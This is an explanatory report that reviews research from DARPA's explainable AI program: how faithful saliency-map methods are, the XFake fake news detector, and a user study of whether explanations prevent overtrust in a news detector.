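Fong and Vedaldi did not expect their method to be especially good at locating objects, because it looks for the smallest decisive part of an image or for a misleading correlation. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask fell on a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. They blurred each object by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the network. In a photograph of a truck, a rival method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the network's score for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

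Recent work evaluates faithfulness and localisation separately. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), for example, uses a different test for each. It measures faithfulness by hiding patches of the image in order of their saliency and tracking the network's confidence.

Du and colleagues report no such deletion test, although the second term of L₂ already gave them the probability that remains after removing the highlighted region. They argue instead that the elephant and zebra maps fit human cognition, since people also recognise an elephant by its head and a zebra by its stripes. This makes the maps plausible without showing that they are faithful to how the classifier made its prediction.

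### Sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), published two months after the KDD conference, presented two tests that work even when nobody knows the right explanation. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output end, and draws the map again. The second trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its maps with those of a properly trained network. If a map barely changes, it can't be explaining anything the network learned.

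Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that discards negative values, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps of a bird looked nearly the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces images very similar to some saliency maps.

The KDD paper includes neither check, Adebayo and colleagues did not test guided feature inversion, and there is no known later test of it. Its first stage would fail part of the randomisation check because it uses no layer after the pooling layer, so randomising only those later layers would leave its map unchanged. The full method would probably pass, but this is a guess based on the fact that its second stage uses those layers and that Grad-CAM, which also combines late channels, passed.

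Passing the randomisation test would be modest evidence. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed too when the images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Researchers still use the test as a minimum standard. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier with built-in saliency maps, and the maps changed a lot when the weights were random.

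### Blended images

Every mask method relies on the network's response to images that no camera would take. Dabkowski and Gal point out that removing evidence can also add evidence. If green paint covers part of a picture, the network may classify the paint as grass and become more confident that the picture shows a giraffe. Blurring adds less evidence, but it removes little from scenes without fine detail, such as a seashore. This is a problem in the boat example because blurred water still looks like water, so the mask could leave the water out and barely lower the "boat" score.

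The best defence of guided feature inversion is that the network's inner layers constrain it. A weighted sum of 14 × 14 channels is too coarse to produce the fine patterns that fool networks, and stage one favours blends that the network processes much like a natural photograph.

Independent work supports the general idea. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. Without further constraints, such changes are usually scattered and meaningless to people. When they also penalised changes in the network's inner activations, the image changes were concentrated on the objects, and the best localisation error fell from 46% to 43%.

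This reply is only partly convincing, because the term that matches the inner activations appears in L₁ but not in L₂, so nothing enforces it during the 70 steps that produce the final map. Elliott and colleagues kept their matching term throughout the search. Better localisation shows that the maps are tidier, but it doesn't show that they are more faithful, because a mask made of object-like channels will tend to look like an object even if the network relied on something else.

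Deletion tests have the same problem with unnatural images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, warns that the results of these tests depend on the size of the deleted pieces, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the true one. It also describes an earlier benchmark that deleted the highlighted pixels and then retrained the network. Several saliency methods did little better than random rankings on that benchmark.

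A careful test of saliency maps now needs several controls. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) fills deleted pixels of a mammogram with values interpolated from their neighbours, and compares deleting the most salient pixels first with deleting the least salient first. It also compares the saliency maps with maps from two other sources: networks with random weights, and a simple filter that finds small conspicuous spots without using a classifier.

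### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies the mathematical limits of attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

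The theorems show that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting how the model would behave if a feature changed. For instance, a score of zero doesn't mean the model ignores the feature.

These theorems don't apply to guided feature inversion because it isn't complete. Its mask always runs from 0 to 1, and the toy mask above adds up to 1.25 whether the network's confidence is 95% or 2%. That doesn't guarantee the method is reliable, though. Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to decide exactly what you want to know and then query the model many times still applies. For the boat network, that could mean replacing the water in a few hundred photographs and counting how often the label changes.

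*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. But the proof relies on several good models ranking the features differently, so it seems to matter less for explaining one fixed network than for claims about which features matter in general.

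### A companion method for text, and later inversion

The group also built an explanation method for recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and keep a running summary of it. In *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2019) write the summary after word t as hₜ = aₜ·hₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where aₜ is the fraction of the old summary that the network keeps and uₜ is what it adds. The final score is a weighted sum of the last summary, so it splits into one contribution per word, which is the word's update multiplied by all the later fractions. For example, an update of 2 contributes 0.5 if the network keeps half of the summary at each of the next two words. The method can also score phrases, so it can show that "dislike" counts against a positive review while "not dislike" counts for it. The split is exact for one common type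 of recurrent network and approximate for another, the LSTM. For this method, the group ran a deletion test on 142 two-part film-review texts. Deleting the part with the highest score lowered an LSTM's confidence by 0.318 on average, against 0.253 for the best competing method, although on another network the difference was only 0.311 to 0.301. The method also helped explain a mistake in which an LSTM classified a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with 99.97% confidence, by showing that "terribly" was the word most responsible.

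*Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (2019) lists guided feature inversion among the methods that invert networks to understand them, but itself uses inversion as an attack. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021), by Deng, Zou and colleagues including Du and Hu, drops the mask because masks can trigger artefacts and are too smooth to show fine detail. Its method trains a reverse version of each layer to reconstruct that layer's input, working back from the prediction to the image. On VGG-19, 64.8% of the most salient pixels fell inside the human-drawn box, against 51.8% for the best competing method tested, but the paper doesn't compare the method with guided feature inversion. It also tests faithfulness more directly by feeding the reconstructed images back into small networks. The class scores changed by 10% to 21% on average, so the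 reconstructions kept most, but not all, of what the networks had used.

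## The fake news detector and its tests with users

XFake, the fake news detector on the project's website, was the team's most direct use of mimic learning. A four-page paper, *XFake*, introduced it at the World Wide Web Conference in May 2019. The paper describes three models that each judge a political claim from different evidence and produce their own explanation. The team tested XFake with 147 people and later built another detector for a larger user study.

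### How XFake judges a claim

The first model, MIMIC, uses a claim's subject, speaker, target and context as well as the statement itself. A deep neural network, the teacher, learns from claims labelled true or fake and gives each one a probability of being fake. A set of 80 decision trees, the student, then learns to reproduce these probabilities instead of the original labels.

The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the labels. For example, the teacher might give one fake claim a 0.95 probability of being fake and another 0.55. Both claims have the same label, but the student can learn from the probabilities that the second was borderline. This should bring the trees closer to the teacher's accuracy than labels alone would. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the teacher or for trees trained without one, so it's unclear how much the teacher helped.

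To explain a verdict, XFake scores each attribute by its importance in the trees. It also draws all 80 trees and highlights the claim's path through each one. The trees appear to make the prediction themselves, so these explanations avoid the usual weakness of mimic learning, which is that the student model may not match the teacher model. But Lipton's objection about size applies, since a user can easily follow one tree but won't add up the results of 80.

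ATTN, the second model, takes only the statement as input. It is a convolutional network with an attention layer, and it shades the words or short phrases that get the most weight. As the dispute over attention showed, a heavily weighted word may have had little effect on the prediction.

PERT uses eight features of a statement rather than its meaning: the proportions of adjectives, nouns, verbs and proper nouns, a sentiment score, the length, and whether the text contains a question mark or an exclamation mark. To measure a feature's importance, XFake replaces its value with random noise drawn from the same distribution and measures how much the prediction changes. If noise in the adjective feature moved the probability of "fake" from 0.70 to 0.55, adjectives would score 0.15. Removing the feature and retraining the model would be the cleanest test, but that takes a lot of computing. Like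 permutation importance, XFake's method can create impossible inputs, such as a statement that is 60% nouns and 50% verbs.

The data were 5,104 claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, split evenly between true and fake. The team used 4,083 for training, 510 for validation and 511 for testing. It reduced PolitiFact's graded ratings to two, so "half true" became true and "mostly false" became fake. XFake's final score is a weighted sum of the three models' outputs:

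| Model | Evidence | Validation accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Attributes of the claim | 67.1% | 0.36 |
| ATTN | Words in the statement | 67.3% | 0.36 |
| PERT | Eight linguistic features | 53.2% | 0.28 |

PERT got about 271 of the 510 validation claims right, barely more than the 255 expected from coin flips, and the difference could easily be luck. It still has more than a quarter of the vote because the weights are proportional to accuracy, a rule that would give even a coin flip a weight of 0.27. The paper gives no accuracy for the combined system.

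In the paper's worked example, XFake gives a claim a 76% probability of being fake. It shades words such as "invited" and "Russia", and PERT treats the proportions of nouns, proper nouns and adjectives as signs that the claim is fake. XFake also retrieves similar claims from its training data, including one chosen because it contains the word "Obama". A user learns something about the detector from these explanations but very little about whether the claim is true.

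The 147 testers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They checked facts and guessed XFake's predictions. The paper reports that explanations helped users understand the system and predict its output, but also made them take longer. It gives no figures, citing lack of space, so the result is hard to evaluate.

### A second detector for a larger study

*Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines whether explanations help people share more true news, understand the detector and trust it appropriately. The paper appeared in May 2021 at ICWSM, a social media research conference.

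For this study the team trained a new detector on 4,638 headlines from the fact-checking website Snopes and 30,599 related articles from Google searches. They gave each article the label of the Snopes headline it was related to and accepted the resulting errors as noise. For example, a newspaper report debunking a hoax would have been labeled fake news.

The detector averaged the outputs of four models. The first used only the headline, with attention over its words, and reached 72.00% accuracy. The second used attention to identify important articles and sentences, and reached 76.04%. The third used mimic learning, with a student model of 60 trees, to score the importance of the headline, the articles and their source, and reached 72.08%. The fourth applied attention to the words of the articles, but the paper gives no separate accuracy for it.

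The average of all four reached 73.65%, below the best single model. Averaging works well when models make different mistakes, but here it mostly seems to have weakened the best model's predictions. Mohseni and colleagues chose this design to compare types of explanation rather than to maximise accuracy.

The design also made the explanations less faithful, because the verdict came from all four models but each explanation came from only one. A heatmap could therefore show why the headline model classified a story as fake even when the other models' results had overridden that classification. The researchers also removed very small scores from the heatmaps, which made them clearer but somewhat less faithful.

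### What the participants did

Participants went through a queue of news stories, each with a headline and related articles, until they had shared 12 that they believed were true. They could also report a story as fake or skip it. Half the stories in the queue were fake.

There were five conditions, and each participant saw only one:

- **No AI:** headlines and articles only.
- **Verdict only:** the detector's prediction and its confidence.
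- **Heatmaps:** the verdict, plus shading on important words in the headline and articles.
- **Articles and sources:** the verdict, plus charts of how much each article and source mattered, and the top three sentences of each article.
- **All explanations:** everything above.

Participants had to click to see the detector's verdict and could ignore it. In every condition, the researchers arranged the queue so that the detector was wrong on one story in four. They didn't tell participants about this pattern or whether any verdict was right.

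The team recruited 220 experienced Mechanical Turk workers at $10 an hour. It removed 19 who had spent less than ten minutes on the task or had barely interacted with it. The remaining 201, about 40 per condition, spent an average of 32 minutes reviewing news.

The table gives the averages that the paper reports:

| Condition | Shared stories that were true | Correct guesses of the AI's verdict | Users' estimate of AI accuracy | Agreement with AI |
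|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68.4% | – | – | – |
| Verdict only | not given | not given | 53.05% | about 70% |
| Heatmaps | not given | 54.65% | 45.55% | 51% |
| Articles and sources | not given | not given | 58.70% | about 70% |
| All explanations | 75.05% | 62.20% | 50.38% | about 70% |

### Did explanations help?

People with all the explanations shared more true news than people with no AI. The difference was less than one story in 12, or about 0.6 standard deviations, and it was at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.050). They also did better at reporting fake stories, where the evidence was somewhat stronger (p = 0.019). But they didn't do significantly better than people who saw only the AI's verdict, so the benefit may have come entirely from the AI's predictions. Anyone who shared the stories that the AI called true would have scored about 75% as well.

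To test participants' mental models of the AI, the researchers asked them to guess its verdict on the last four stories. People who saw all the explanations did better than people who saw heatmaps (p = 0.017), but no group that saw explanations did better than the group that saw only the verdict. Four questions are a very coarse test, and the best group averaged about two and a half right answers, when guessing would give two.

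The evidence that explanations improved users' mental models comes mainly from written answers. When asked how the AI reasoned, 63.5% of the heatmap group mentioned keywords, against 17.9% of those who saw only the verdict. In the articles-and-sources group, 62.0% mentioned related articles and their sources, against 31.7% of the heatmap group. These answers may partly describe what the display showed. The detector also used the same four models in every condition, so "it looks for keywords" was an incomplete description of how it worked.

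Users can learn what a detector relies on without learning to predict its verdicts. A user who sees "Russia" shaded knows that the word mattered, but not whether the detector will label the next story about Russia true or fake. One participant felt confident about how the detector worked, then apparently matched only one of its four verdicts. To share more true news, a user would need to spot the stories that the detector gets wrong, and knowing about the news helps more with that than knowing about the detector.

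Mohseni and colleagues found that people who were better at guessing the AI's verdicts also shared more true news (r = 0.305). They suggest that a better mental model helps users avoid the AI's mistakes. But the AI was right three times out of four, so anyone good at judging news would tend to do well on both measures, even without understanding the AI.

### Was the lower trust appropriate?

The heatmap group trusted the AI least. Its members agreed with the AI much less often than any other group did (p < 0.001), and they rated the AI's accuracy significantly lower than the articles-and-sources group did (p = 0.024). The researchers think these users sensibly lost trust after seeing that the detector relied on keywords.

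This is a reasonable response to a keyword detector in general, since it could fail badly on stories written in a different style. But in the experiment, the AI's verdicts were as accurate for the heatmap group as for the other groups. Every group underestimated the AI's accuracy on average, and the heatmap group underestimated it most, so by this measure there was no average overtrust to prevent.

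A story counted as agreement only if the user had opened the AI's verdict, and the heatmap group used the AI significantly less than the group with all the explanations. Part of the fall in the agreement rate to 51% could therefore come from users not opening the verdict rather than rejecting it.

The abstract of the 2020 version says that participants adjusted their trust "accordingly for model limitations". Mohseni and colleagues changed this in the published abstract to "according to their perceptions of model limitations", which fits the evidence better.

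The participants also had little at stake, unlike the intelligence analysts DARPA had in mind. The heatmaps used attention weights, so the study doesn't show whether the problem lies with explanations in general or only with these. Better detectors with more faithful explanations might have led to different results.

### How the study fits DARPA's measures

Gunning and Aha list satisfaction, mental models, task performance and trust as measures, and add for "extra credit" whether users can find and correct the system's errors. They also describe experiments that compare full explanations, partial explanations and no explanations, with a standard non-explainable system as a further control. The ICWSM study had the first three conditions but used people without AI as its other control. That comparison shows whether the AI helped, but not whether making a detector explainable reduces its accuracy.

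The study covered mental models and task performance reasonably well for its size. It reported no satisfaction ratings and gave users no way to correct the detector. Gunning and Aha wanted to measure whether users know when to trust a system and when not to. An overall agreement rate can't measure that because it combines responses to right and wrong advice. Researchers need separate rates to distinguish someone who accepts every verdict from someone who rejects only the wrong ones.

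### Later evidence on over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the usual definition of over-reliance, which is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong or handing it decisions it shouldn't make. The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) directly measured whether people accepted wrong output by giving them AI advice with or without a plain-language explanation. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% overrode it if it came without an explanation and 37.7% if it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

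Explanations improved the overall score for appropriate reliance because people followed good advice more often. Over-reliance did not fall, and people still followed around 60% of wrong advice.

The best summary of how explanations affect performance is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Compared with no AI, AI with explanations improved people's decisions by 0.52 standard deviations. Compared with AI alone, the improvement was only 0.09, and in the studies with a low risk of bias it was 0.05 and not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag measured whether decisions were correct, not how much people relied on the AI, so the meta-analysis can't show whether explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice.

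Mohseni and colleagues had found the same pattern: people did better using AI with explanations than using no AI, but not better than using AI without explanations. Their study had about 40 people per condition, and reliably detecting an effect of the size Haag found, 0.09 standard deviations, would take about 1,900. Their result can't rule out a small benefit from explanations, but the later evidence suggests that any benefit is small on average.

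There may be exceptions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance, cites another titled "Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making". An explanation seems most likely to reduce overreliance when it makes a wrong answer easy to check. For fake news, a link to the original speech would probably help more than shading the word "Russia".

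### The end of the program and its software

The program ended in 2021. In their retrospective, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) count about 12,700 participants in its user studies, of whom about 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example on Mechanical Turk. They call user studies the gold standard for assessing explanations. They also report some evidence that training a system to explain itself can improve its performance, which weakens the program's original assumption that explainability and performance are in tension.

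DARPA had planned to test the teams on common problems but decided that exploring a variety would be more valuable. In the final year, the Naval Research Laboratory scored how well the teams had designed their user studies. This probably encouraged better experiments, but it left no direct comparison of the eleven teams' systems. The retrospective gives no overall figure for how much explanations helped users. Gunning and colleagues conclude that there is no universal solution because different users need different explanations.

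DARPA collected the program's code, data and papers in a public toolkit called XAITK. Its index, *Capabilities by Tag*, includes two contributions from the Texas A&M team. The first is the detector from the ICWSM study. Its entry, *Detecting Mis-Information with XAI*, warns that some of the news labels are time-sensitive and that a more reliable system would need trustworthy data. The entry also states "No significant failures observed", although the detector misclassified about a quarter of its test stories.

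XDeep is a software package for developers who want to explain a trained deep neural network. *XDeep* (2019) describes it as a collection of existing local and global post-hoc methods. A developer can load an image classifier and draw a Grad-CAM saliency map in a few lines of code. XAITK's toolkit entry, *XDeep*, notes that the package supports a limited number of methods and works only for classification.

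XDeep doesn't seem to have developed much further. Its code page, DATA Lab's *XDeep*, calls it a pre-release version awaiting final testing and lists no published releases. It runs only on Python 3.6, which has been unsupported since 2021.

The toolkit, XAITK, has outlasted the Texas A&M software. The software company Kitware now develops it for testing AI in the US Department of Defense, and Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on it and a companion toolkit. But Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes XAITK as a platform for saliency maps, currently focused on computer vision, which leaves out text classifiers such as the fake news detector.
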